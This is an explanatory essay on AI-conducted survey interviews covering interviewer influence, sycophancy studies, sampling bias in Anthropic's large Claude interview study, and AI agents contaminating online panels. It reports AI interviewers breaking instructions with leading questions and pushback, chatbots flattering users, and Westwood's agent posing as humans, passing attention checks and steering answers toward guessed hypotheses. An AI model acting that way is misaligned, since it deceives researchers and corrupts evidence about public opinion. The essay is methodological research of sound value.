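*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI interview changes people's opinions. The researchers, mostly from Ohio State University and the University of Houston, recruited 2,243 US adults from an opt-in platform in December 2024 and randomly assigned them to five groups. The topics were whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. The AI interviewer was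 instructed to ask no more than three follow-up questions on each topic.

| Group | What participants did on each topic | Median time for the whole survey, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed question only | Chose an answer on a seven-point scale | 7 |
| Closed question, then "why?" | Chose an answer, then explained it in a text box | 9 |
| Closed question, then AI | Chose an answer, then discussed it with the AI | 12 |
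| AI only | Discussed the topic with the AI | 13 |
| AI, then closed question | Discussed the topic, then chose an answer | 14.5 |

Compared with people given the text box, those interviewed by the AI gave on average 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. They were almost as satisfied with the survey as everyone else.

The interviews also affected the closed answers. People who talked to the AI first were more supportive of legal status for immigrants, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale (about 0.18 standard deviations), but their views on tariffs showed no such shift. Ohio State University's press release on the experiment, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), does not mention this result, although it matters most to anyone who wants to use an AI interview to measure public opinion.

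These people may not have changed their minds. The survey introduced the closed question with "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through", which might have suggested that their answers should have developed. Also, people rated how much they agreed with a statement about immigration, but said whether tariffs were good or bad. Acquiescence could therefore have contributed to the shift on immigration, if talking to the interviewer made people more agreeable.

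Austin and colleagues repeated the closed questions later in the survey, after a set of unrelated ones. This let them see how often people changed their answers and whether the answers moved towards the ends of the scale. The table shows the differences from the group that answered only closed questions.

| | After explaining "why?" in a text box | After discussing it with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extra people who changed their answer on immigration | 6 in 100 | 13 in 100 |
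| Extra people who changed their answer on tariffs | 3 in 100 | 8 in 100 |
| Movement towards the extremes on immigration, in scale points | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Movement towards the extremes on tariffs, in scale points | 0.024 | 0.045 |

A movement of 0.064 is very small, equivalent to about six more people in every 100 moving one step outwards, for instance from "agree" to "strongly agree". The text box had a similar effect on immigration, so most of the polarisation there may come from having to give reasons rather than from the AI. However, the AI made more people change their answers than the text box did.

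The researchers also checked whether the interview affected some types of people more than others. Of 588 comparisons, 22 were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly 29 expected by chance at the 5% threshold. The effects were similar for people who failed an attention check.

Whether a changed answer is better or worse depends on what researchers want to know. To predict how people would vote tomorrow, they need the opinions people hold without an interview. But Irving and Askell wanted the preferences people would have on reflection, and an interview that makes people think might bring them closer to those. This justifies changing people's answers only if the interviewer is even-handed, for example by giving the price of food as fair a hearing as the suffering of chickens.

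### Chatbots that agree with people

Many language models are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users or agree with them too readily. If an AI interviewer does this, people might become surer of what they already thought. So far, experiments have tested chatbots that advise people or discuss issues with them. Unlike a good interviewer, these chatbots give their own opinions and arguments.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the case closest to moral judgement. In the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Because there was no group without a chatbot, we can't tell how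 much of the gap came from the sycophantic chatbot encouraging people and how much from the other one making them doubt themselves.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include such a group. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they hadn't. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. An even more sycophantic version brought people together less, but didn't leave them further apart than having no chat.

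If talking to an AI brings people's views closer together, a study of values will also overstate how much the public agrees. But the convergence was stronger when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more opposing arguments, and was unrelated to how many questions it asked. So an interviewer that only asks questions should have less of this effect.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. The chatbot's level of sycophancy did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions, although with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Participants rated the version that put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Designers who use participants' satisfaction to improve an AI interviewer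 may therefore end up with one that flatters.

### Designing a study to detect the influence

The simplest safeguard is to randomly assign some participants to answer the same closed questions on a plain form, with no interviewer. Suppose 55% of 1,000 people who fill in the form call factory farming wrong, compared with 61% of 1,000 who have just had the interview. The interview then raised the figure by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The comparison shows how much the result depends on the method, but not why, and the form has faults of its own. A third group that answers a fixed "why?" in a text box, as in Austin and colleagues' experiment, would show how much of the difference comes from giving reasons rather than from the AI.

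The order of the closed question and the interview also needs to be random. The conversation can affect every answer to the closed question if that question always comes last, but people may spend the conversation defending what they chose if it always comes first. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, the order even affected the reasons supporters of tariffs gave. They talked more about domestic production when they had answered the closed question first, and more about protecting jobs when the interview came first. Randomising the order lets researchers measure such effects, though it doesn't remove them.

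Assigning participants at random to different interviewer models as well shows whether the result depends on one of them. Models differ in how much influence they can have. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) had seven models try to persuade people on political issues and found that Claude models were the most persuasive. The ranking may differ in interviews, because an interviewer isn't instructed to persuade. Varying the model also can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested were highly sycophantic as a group, endorsing users' actions 50% more often than people did.

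Finally, researchers need to check the transcripts for leading questions. Austin and colleagues did this with a language model and found that the AI interviewer broke its instructions in about half of the interviews. Nearly all of these interviews contained double-barrelled questions, such as "Is factory farming cruel, and should the government ban it?" Only a little over 60% of respondents answered both parts. The AI also corrected respondents in about 6% of interviews and pushed back against their views in about 5%, which is more worrying for neutrality, although many of the cases marked as pushback were harmless requests for examples. The researchers may have caused some of this pressure themselves by instructing the AI to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments.

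People should do at least part of this checking. The same researchers asked a language model to summarise why people supported legal status for immigrants. It produced sensible categories but estimated poorly how common they were. In one summary, it rated family and humanitarian concerns (actual share 14%) as highly prevalent and the lack of a criminal record (49%) as only moderately prevalent.

Comparing how the interviewer treats each side is also useful. If it asks 30% of factory farming's critics whether they have considered food prices, but only 10% of its defenders whether they have considered the animals, it is putting more pressure on the critics, even if each question seems reasonable on its own. People reading the transcripts should not know each person's final answer to the closed question, or they may look harder for bias in some transcripts than in others.

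If 5% of interviews contain a leading question, a random sample of 60 transcripts has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05. If only 1% do, researchers would have to read about 300 for the same chance. But leading questions that rare can't change the overall result by more than 1 percentage point, even if they reverse the answer every time. A slightly warmer tone towards one side in every interview could change the result more, and would be much harder to spot in a single transcript.

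## Who takes part and whom they represent

Researchers could draw wrong conclusions about the public if an AI interviewer talked to an unusual set of people, even if it never influenced their answers. Representativeness is how closely the people who answered match, on the matter studied, the population that researchers want to describe. For example, a sample can match the population in age and region but still contain too large a share of people who care about chickens.

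### Anthropic's 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on a study in which an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages over one week in December 2025. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The largest earlier studies the company found had about 60,000 participants each.

According to Anthropic's announcement of the study (2025), participants needed a personal Claude.ai account at least two weeks old, and they might see a pop-up invitation when they used Claude. Anthropic did not offer the interviewer on its products for businesses. Anthropic writes that it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account, but these limits made the invitation narrower. People who had tried Claude, found it useless and left were unlikely to see it.

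The interview took 10 to 15 minutes. In a transcript that one participant published as *[INT.001] Anthropic Research Study*, the interviewer first asks the person not to share private details, such as health information. There were four main questions, each with follow-ups that depended on the answers:

1. What did you last use an AI chatbot for?
2. If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?
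3. Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision?
4. Could AI develop in ways that go against your vision or your values?

None of these questions is about right and wrong, so the study mainly measures what people want and fear. The second question is also worded as if AI has something to offer, so someone who wants less AI in their life would have to reject the question to say so. Only 1% of people described no vision.

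Claude then classified the answers, recording one main hope per person but every concern they raised (2.3 on average), so the two halves of this table are not comparable.

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Managing daily life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
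| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak governance of AI | 14.7% |
| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

When asked, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards their vision. Many people first talked about productivity and mentioned time with their families only when the interviewer asked what being more productive would let them do. A questionnaire might have missed this. But the follow-up question also invited people to name a nobler goal than productivity, so social desirability bias may have contributed to their answers.

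The percentages also depend on how Claude counted. About 27% of people named unreliability when asked about their concerns, but 37% complained about it somewhere in the interview.

Claude also rated each transcript's attitude to AI from 1 to 7, and 67% scored 5 or more. Anthropic's regional chart labels the other third "negative", though that third presumably includes neutral interviews rated 4.

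| Region | Interviews, to the nearest thousand | Not positive about AI | Concerned about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 23,000 | 34.5% | 24.6% |
| Western Europe | 15,000 | 35.6% | 22.5% |
| East Asia | 10,000 | 34.5% | 21.9% |
| Southern and Eastern Europe | 9,000 | 34.0% | 22.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8,000 | 26.3% | 18.5% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 30.8% | 21.5% |
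| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 28.3% | 19.3% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,000 | 24.2% | 18.2% |
| Middle East | 2,000 | 29.2% | 19.9% |
| Oceania | 2,000 | 35.5% | 24.3% |
| North Africa | 1,000 | 30.6% | 18.2% |
| Central Asia | Under 500 | 31.1% | 15.9% |

North America and Western Europe supplied almost half of the interviews, whereas South Asia, home to about a quarter of the world's people, supplied 6%. This imbalance hardly affects the overall attitude to AI, because the share of people who are not positive must lie between the lowest regional figure, 24.2%, and the highest, 35.6%, however the regions are weighted.

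The bigger problem is who took part within each region. Sim reports in *81,000 People Share their Views on AI* that Britain alone supplied 3,219 interviews. That is about three times the size of a typical national poll, but everyone interviewed was a Claude user. Comparing countries is harder still, because Claude users in Uganda may differ from other Ugandans much more than Claude users in Denmark differ from other Danes. Anthropic gives this as one possible reason people in poorer countries seemed more positive about AI.

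Anthropic acknowledges that it interviewed active users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it. It also notes that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, so people may have dwelt on the positive and put less effort into the later answers. *What do you want from AI?*, an essay that cites the study's methods appendix, gives some evidence of this: 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their vision, but only 88.1% did so about their concerns.

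The order of the questions could also have affected one of the main findings, that people who mention a benefit of AI often fear the matching harm. For example, people who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to worry about becoming dependent on it. Anthropic replies that the interview's structure should affect all five pairs of benefits and harms it studied about equally, and points out that these ratios varied from 1.6 to 3.0. This is a reasonable argument that question order isn't the only cause. Some of the overlap may still come from talkative people, who mention more benefits and more harms than others.

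The day after publishing the study, Anthropic corrected the sentence "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively" to "Globally, 67% of interviewees expressed net positive sentiment toward AI". The original sentence was about people in general, but the study had no data on most of them. The word "people" remains in the study's title, and some press coverage made broader claims. The Next Web titled its article *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, though the article acknowledges near the end that the sample was not representative.

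### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the error that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The term ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer a person would give. It is positive if people who would say yes are more likely to take part.

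To derive the formula, let R be 1 for everyone who takes part and 0 for everyone else, and let G be each person's answer. The population average of R is the sampling rate, f = n / N, so the average answer in the sample is the population average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula, since (1 − f) / f = (N − n) / n.

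As an illustration, take 80,500 volunteers from a population of 80.5 million that is evenly split on a yes/no question, so that σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.01, the error is

0.01 × √(80,419,500 / 80,500) × 0.5 ≈ 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.158

The study would report that about 66% of people say yes when the true figure is 50%. That error of about 16 percentage points is close to the standard error of a simple random sample of ten people, which is √(0.25 / 10) ≈ 0.158. So 80,500 volunteers would be about as informative as ten people drawn at random.

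In this example, a correlation ρ of 0.01 is nearly a third of the maximum, 0.032, which ρ would reach if every volunteer said yes. Converting 0.01 into participation rates makes it easier to judge whether it is plausible.

| How much likelier "yes" people are to take part | ρ | Share the study reports | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.0015 | 52.4% | 441 |
| 1.5 times | 0.0063 | 60.0% | 25 |
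| 1.9 times | 0.01 | 65.8% | 10 |

A ratio of 1.9 is large but not implausible for a voluntary interview about AI. Even a ratio of 1.1, which is too small to notice, reduces 80,500 interviews to the equivalent of 441.

Meng also shows that, for a given ρ, the error relative to that of a random sample of the same size grows with the square root of the population size. But ρ may change when the population is larger. If the 80,500 volunteers came from 805 million people, and people who would answer "yes" were still 1.9 times as likely to take part, the study would again report 66%, but ρ would be smaller.

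Researchers can't calculate ρ from the interviews alone, because the interviews include only people who took part. Meng used the result of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate ρ at about −0.005 for people's reports that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, reports from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

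Most of Anthropic's findings can't be checked against a true answer, but researchers can still check how sensitive a result is to who accepted the invitation. Of the people interviewed, 67% were positive about AI, which is odds of 67 to 33. If positive users were 1.5 times as likely as others to accept, dividing the odds by 1.5 gives a true share of about 58% among the users invited. If they were twice as likely, the true share would be about 50%. The interviews therefore don't establish that most Claude users are positive about AI, let alone most people.

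### Surveys of vaccination

COVID-19 vaccination allowed a test of survey accuracy, because health authorities counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official figures from January to May 2021. One recruited through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week, and another, run by the US Census Bureau, had about 75,000 every two weeks. By May, the Facebook survey overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's survey by 14. The third, a poll by Axios and Ipsos with only about 1,000 responses a week, was reliable.

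The official count was uncertain. Allowing for a 5% error in it, the Facebook survey's estimate was 14 to 20 points too high, far more than its tiny margin of error. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people.

A test in India gave a similar result. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared an opt-in survey that typically had 25,000 respondents with a designed survey that had 2,700. Both overstated vaccination, the opt-in survey by 37 points on average and the designed survey by 14, which is still a large error.

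*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that Meng's framework leaves out errors other than sampling bias. For example, some people may have said they were vaccinated when they weren't, and the calculation would count their false answers as sampling bias. Meng himself writes that the formula applies only if the recorded answers can be trusted. In an AI interview, the interviewer's influence and mistakes in coding the answers would add to the error from self-selection or partly cancel it.

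The reply adds that the framework doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. A survey that gets the level wrong can still track them, but only if its bias stays the same. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of adults aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 points. Seven of the eight surveys that began in the first half of 2021 understated vaccination, while most of the later ones overstated it. Comparing an early survey with a late one would therefore have exaggerated the rise. Repeating Anthropic's interviews every year would carry a similar risk, because the mix of people who use Claude will change as well as their opinions.

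### A survey of the American public

Anthropic has also surveyed people who don't use AI. For the first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. The survey was an ordinary online questionnaire, so it is useful to compare with the interviews.

YouGov drew participants from its online panel. It aimed for about 1,000 people in each state, or 500 in several small ones, and set quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity. Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but this covers only sampling error. In Pew's comparison of panels, opt-in samples were off by an average of 5.8 points, so the true uncertainty is probably several points.

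The most common hope was curing diseases such as cancer, which 48% of Americans put among their top three from a list of 17. The most common fear was job loss (64%), followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%). About 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it.

The survey also shows how much a study can miss by including only AI users. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. A study of users would understate the worry whether using AI calms people or worried people avoid it. But on government involvement, people who used AI daily both at work and at home were close to everyone else, at 74%.

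Some differences between the two studies' results probably come from their questions rather than their samples. Only 24.6% of the North Americans whom Claude interviewed raised jobs or the economy as a concern, compared with 54% of people in the Public Record survey who use AI daily at work. Most of this gap probably arose because YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", whereas Claude's interviewees had to think of the concern themselves. Claude also asked interviewees what AI could do for them, and curing cancer is a less obvious answer to that question than to one about hopes for AI in general.

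### What weighting can repair

When a sample has too many people of one kind, weighting corrects it by counting their answers less. For example, if researchers asked 1,000 people about factory farming and graduates were twice as common in the sample as in the population, weighting would reduce how much each graduate's answer counts.

| | Share of adults | Share of sample | Weight | Call it wrong, in the sample |
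|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 60% |
| No degree | 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 40% |

Each weight is the group's share of adults divided by its share of the sample. Without weights, the share who call factory farming wrong is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. With weights, it is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%.

This is correct only if the graduates who took part have the same opinions as other graduates, and likewise for people without degrees. Suppose animal lovers in both groups were more likely to answer, and the true shares are 50% of graduates and 35% of people without degrees. The true total is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 35% = 39.5%, so the weighted survey is still 6.5 points too high. In India, the opt-in survey that overstated vaccination by 37 points was already weighted.

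Weighting also makes an estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 600 graduates and 400 others in the example, it is

(600 × 0.5 + 400 × 1.75)² / (600 × 0.5² + 400 × 1.75²) = 1,000,000 / 1,375 ≈ 727

The Public Record survey also lost precision. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of error of 0.43 points, but the published margin is 0.6, which is what a simple random sample of about 27,000 would give. Much of the loss comes from questioning similar numbers of people in large and small states, which gives better estimates for each state but requires very unequal weights for national estimates.

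The best characteristics to weight by are those closely related to the answer, such as how often people eat meat in a survey on factory farming, or how often they use AI in a study of attitudes to AI. The true population figures would come from a good probability survey, but researchers also need to ask participants for these details. In a later analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude had to infer people's occupations from what they happened to mention, and could infer a career stage for only about half of them.

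Weighting cannot add people who are missing from the sample. If nobody in the sample has stopped using Claude, researchers have no answers from former users to weight more heavily.

### People who decline an AI interview

Some people will answer a questionnaire but not talk to an AI. OpenResearch, a US research organisation, added a chatbot to two surveys of people in its long-running study of cash payments. In the first survey, about 79% agreed to use it for questions about stress. In the second, on employment, 1,396 of 2,120 people (65.8%) agreed, according to OpenResearch's *Can AI Help Surveys Keep Up with How People Work Today?* (2026).

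OpenResearch suggests several reasons for the fall. Work may be a less engaging topic than stress, people who had tried the chatbot may have known they didn't want to use it again, and some may have become more worried about AI or privacy. The pilots can't show how much each contributed. Everyone was already taking part in the organisation's research, so refusal could well be more common among people with no connection to it.

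The effect on the result depends on how many people are missing and how different they are:

bias = share missing × (average of those who took part − average of those missing)

Suppose 34.2% of the people invited to a survey decline, and 60% of participants but 40% of decliners think factory farming is wrong. The survey then overstates the share of invited people who hold this view by 0.342 × 20 ≈ 6.8 percentage points. If researchers know nothing about the decliners' views, they know only that the true share lies between 39.5%, if no decliners think it is wrong, and 73.7%, if all of them do.

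OpenResearch's design can narrow that range because it let people choose an ordinary survey instead of the chatbot. A study of values could ask everyone the same closed question before offering the AI interview. Researchers could then see whether people who declined the interview hold different views, though they still wouldn't know those people's reasons.

Technical problems can also keep out people who are willing to take part. About 29% of the people who agreed to the employment chat ran into a technical error, and network failures alone affected 16%. OpenResearch warns that people with low incomes, old devices or homes in rural areas may find it harder to take part. People who lose their connection might look like they refused in the data, but better software could bring some of them back.

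People who do take part can still have unequal influence on the findings. OpenResearch notes that longer answers may receive more codes even when the person's experiences are no more complex. If 40% of lawyers and 40% of farmers worried about animal suffering, but 90% of the worried lawyers mentioned it and only 45% of the worried farmers did, the study would report 36% for lawyers and 18% for farmers. It would show a large difference in values when the two groups worry at the same rate. Asking everyone directly about animal suffering at the end of the interview would expose the mistake.

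Talkativeness doesn't explain every difference between groups. In Anthropic's interviews, 45% of tradespeople said AI had helped them learn, a higher share than in any group except students, but only 4% said they had seen it weaken anyone's thinking. If tradespeople were just saying less, both figures should be low.

### People without internet access

An interview on Claude.ai can't reach people who are offline, roughly a quarter of the world's population. The resulting error in each country is the share of people offline multiplied by the difference between their answers and those of people online. Suppose 50% of people with internet access say factory farming is wrong, compared with 30% of people without access. An online study would then overstate the national figure by 0.1 × 20 = 2 points in a country where 10% are offline, and by 12 points where 60% are.

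The Public Record survey covered Americans who use the internet, but its results were weighted to match all US residents aged 16 and over. This treats offline Americans as if they had the same opinions as online Americans of similar age, gender, education and ethnicity. That may be roughly true for worries about jobs but is less likely to be true for questions about using AI.

AI telephone interviewers could reach some of these people, provided researchers dial numbers at random instead of recruiting online. Others would need a visit from a human interviewer. Adding a small random sample of offline people to a large online study would be much more useful than adding the same number of online interviews.

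### Whether questions keep their meaning in translation

According to Anthropic, Claude interviews people in their own language, which lets many more people take part. But researchers can compare answers across countries only if the questions mean the same thing in each language.

Moral questions are hard to translate. The usual German word for factory farming, "Massentierhaltung", sounds critical, and the meat industry prefers "Intensivtierhaltung" (intensive animal farming). "Wrong" could be translated as "falsch", which often means "incorrect", or "verwerflich", which is closer to "reprehensible". The translator's choices could easily make Germans appear more or less opposed to factory farming than the British in a survey.

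Translators can agree on and test the wording of an ordinary questionnaire in each language before anyone takes part, and they can do the same for an AI interviewer's main questions. The follow-ups are harder to standardize and test because the model writes them during the conversation, in as many as 70 languages. Coding errors can also differ between languages. The regional differences in attitudes to AI were at most about 11 points, so a modest error of this kind could explain much of some of them.

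One test is to interview bilingual people in a randomly assigned language. If the two groups answer differently, the language has affected their answers, although bilingual people may not be typical of either country. Another test is to describe the same farm to everyone, including the number of animals and the space each one has, and ask whether running it that way is wrong. If 70% of Germans and 55% of Britons object to "factory farming", but 60% and 58% object to the farm described, most of the apparent difference between the countries comes from the label.

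## Answers written by AI in online samples

AI may have written some of the answers in an online sample. Survey websites pay for each completed questionnaire, and an AI agent can fill one in while its owner does something else.

Automated studies are the most exposed to answers written by AI. A human interviewer sitting across from a participant knows that a person is answering, but AI research agents recruit through websites such as Prolific, where nobody meets the participants. If an AI also asks the questions and codes the answers, one language model may be interviewing another while a third summarises the conversation. The transcript would probably read well. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that an agent can write fluently and at length about a shampoo it has never used.

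### People who paste and agents that answer alone

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three situations. A person may take a survey and use a chatbot for some of the answers, usually the open-ended ones. A person may give an agent the link to a survey and have it complete the whole survey. Or agents may hold accounts with a survey company and take survey after survey without human involvement, which is much harder because the company can compare their behaviour over time.

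Participants who use a chatbot may still be giving their own opinion. Someone might type "its cruel but i cant afford the other stuff" and ask a chatbot to fix the spelling, which leaves the moral judgement intact. Someone else might paste in the question and submit whatever comes back. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) note that researchers can't tell these two cases apart.

Their own survey, about drones and privacy, suggests how pasted text could distort a study of values. The answers they suspected of coming from chatbots raised a median of four themes, compared with one in the other answers, and were more alike. The other participants asked drone operators to delete their data nearly three times as often. A researcher who coded all the answers together would credit people with more considerations than most of them had mentioned, and would understate how many wanted their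 data deleted. A researcher who openly uses simulated respondents at least knows that no person answered.

### What an automated respondent can do

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, education and political party. Westwood tested it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. The agent made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

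He also calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers, depending on the poll, would have changed the apparent leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged about 1,600 people. If a candidate leads by 2 points in a poll of that size, she is ahead by 32 people, so 33 extra answers for her opponent reverse the order. The numbers are small mostly because the races were close, and false answers from 33 dishonest people would have the same effect.

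An AI agent can also bias a study by working out what it is for. Westwood gave his agent an experiment on whether people are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. The agent guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers favoured it by 24 points more than those of the people in Mummolo and Peterson's version of the experiment. Mummolo and Peterson had not found this kind of demand effect in human survey-takers.

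These results show what AI agents can do in surveys, but do not measure how often they do it. Westwood does not claim that agents dominate survey panels, and he doubts that anyone will be able to count them exactly. To save time, he had the language model answer most of the questions directly rather than through a survey website, though he showed that the full system could use one. Rothschild and colleagues object in their letter that passing a single survey is far easier than keeping up a credible account on a panel that checks devices and past behaviour. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. Westwood says he published the code that generates the answers and withheld only the scripts that enter them into surveys, to prevent misuse.

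### How false answers change a result

Suppose 50% of people favour an option, 5% of the answers are artificial, and 90% of the artificial answers favour it. The survey reports

0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 90% = 47.5% + 4.5% = 52%

The error is the share of artificial answers multiplied by the difference between artificial and human answers, here 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. The next table keeps the 90% fixed and varies the other values.

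| Artificial share of answers | Reported if 50% of people hold the view | Reported if 2% of people hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.4% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 52.0% | 6.4% |
| 15% | 56.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 66.0% | 37.2% |

As with respondents who say yes to everything, the distortion is worst for rare views. If 5% of answers are artificial and all of them endorse a view that 2% of people hold, its apparent support more than triples. If the artificial answers happened to match the public's, the total would be right, but researchers would have no reason to expect a match on the next question.

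AI agents in a sample can make an experiment's measured effect too small or too large. Suppose two descriptions of a farm produce an 8-point difference in people's answers. If 5% of the sample are agents that ignore the difference between the descriptions, the measured difference falls to 7.6 points. If those agents instead guess the hypothesis and exaggerate the difference by 24 points, as Westwood's agent did, it rises to 9.2. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* estimates, from simulations, that when about 9% of participants use outside help undetected, measured effects can weaken by 10%, so that a study needs up to 30% more people to find them.

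### How common artificial answers are

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, recruiting 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. Their automated check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of scripted bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human answers had an effect several times larger than agents or chatbot help did.

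Gordon told Retraction Watch for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that, before the main study, the checker had classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people without error. False alarms can't be a large problem if the checker flagged so few people in the field. The number of agents it missed is harder to estimate, because the 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether the checker would catch an agent built to avoid detection.

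Prolific built the checker and funded the study. Gordon and one other author work for the company, and Rothschild used to advise it. The remaining authors told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions. Gordon and Rothschild also signed the letter criticising Westwood. The journal PNAS rejected that letter, which discloses the same ties. Prolific has a financial interest in the result because it sells access to participants and offers customers double their money back for any participant the checker flags. Its chief executive, Bradley (2026), cited the study in an open letter questioning whether the problem is as widespread as people say. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate and objects that outsiders can't test the checker. Neither Retraction Watch nor the letter criticising him mentions Westwood having any commercial ties.

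In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who all work at universities, report a newer estimate that doesn't depend on Prolific's checker. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that hardly any of them failed but many agents did. Only 2.4% of the people failed at least one of the five, whereas every commercial agent working without human help did. Among online respondents, the failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped accepting new customers.

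The formula for correcting an AI coder's mistakes also works here. If the tests catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the artificial share on Prolific is

(0.06 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024) ≈ 3.7%

The estimated share of answers written by AI on Mechanical Turk is about 40%. This estimate and the one for Prolific may both be too high, because people at home paste text and look things up in ways that people under supervision don't. Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the people tested in person, so the true share on Prolific could be close to zero.

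| Source | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | People who seemed to use a chatbot | 8% | 84% |
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Answers the participant seemed not to have typed | 9% | Not tested |
| Gordon and colleagues | Automated respondents | 1% or less | 11–16% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failure on any of five tests | 6% | 41% |

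The first two rows describe mid-2025 and mostly concern people using chatbots, so they don't contradict the third. The studies suggest that agents were still rare on the better panels in 2026, while people pasting in text were more common. AI interviews may attract more pasting than ordinary questionnaires because they consist almost entirely of writing.

Westwood and Frederick (2026) were more pessimistic, calling AI contamination "real and substantial" in the title of their letter. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI. Rothschild and colleagues reply that the letter omits the questionnaire and the analysis, and that nothing indicates Westwood and Frederick first took the usual steps to discourage chatbot use. Pasting is also ambiguous evidence. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*,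 45% of participants tried to copy or paste, and some of them may only have been looking up a word.

Westwood and Frederick were responding to *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026), which reported suspected bots among 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time task. Van der Stigchel and colleagues later conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that their markers could not establish that bots had taken part.

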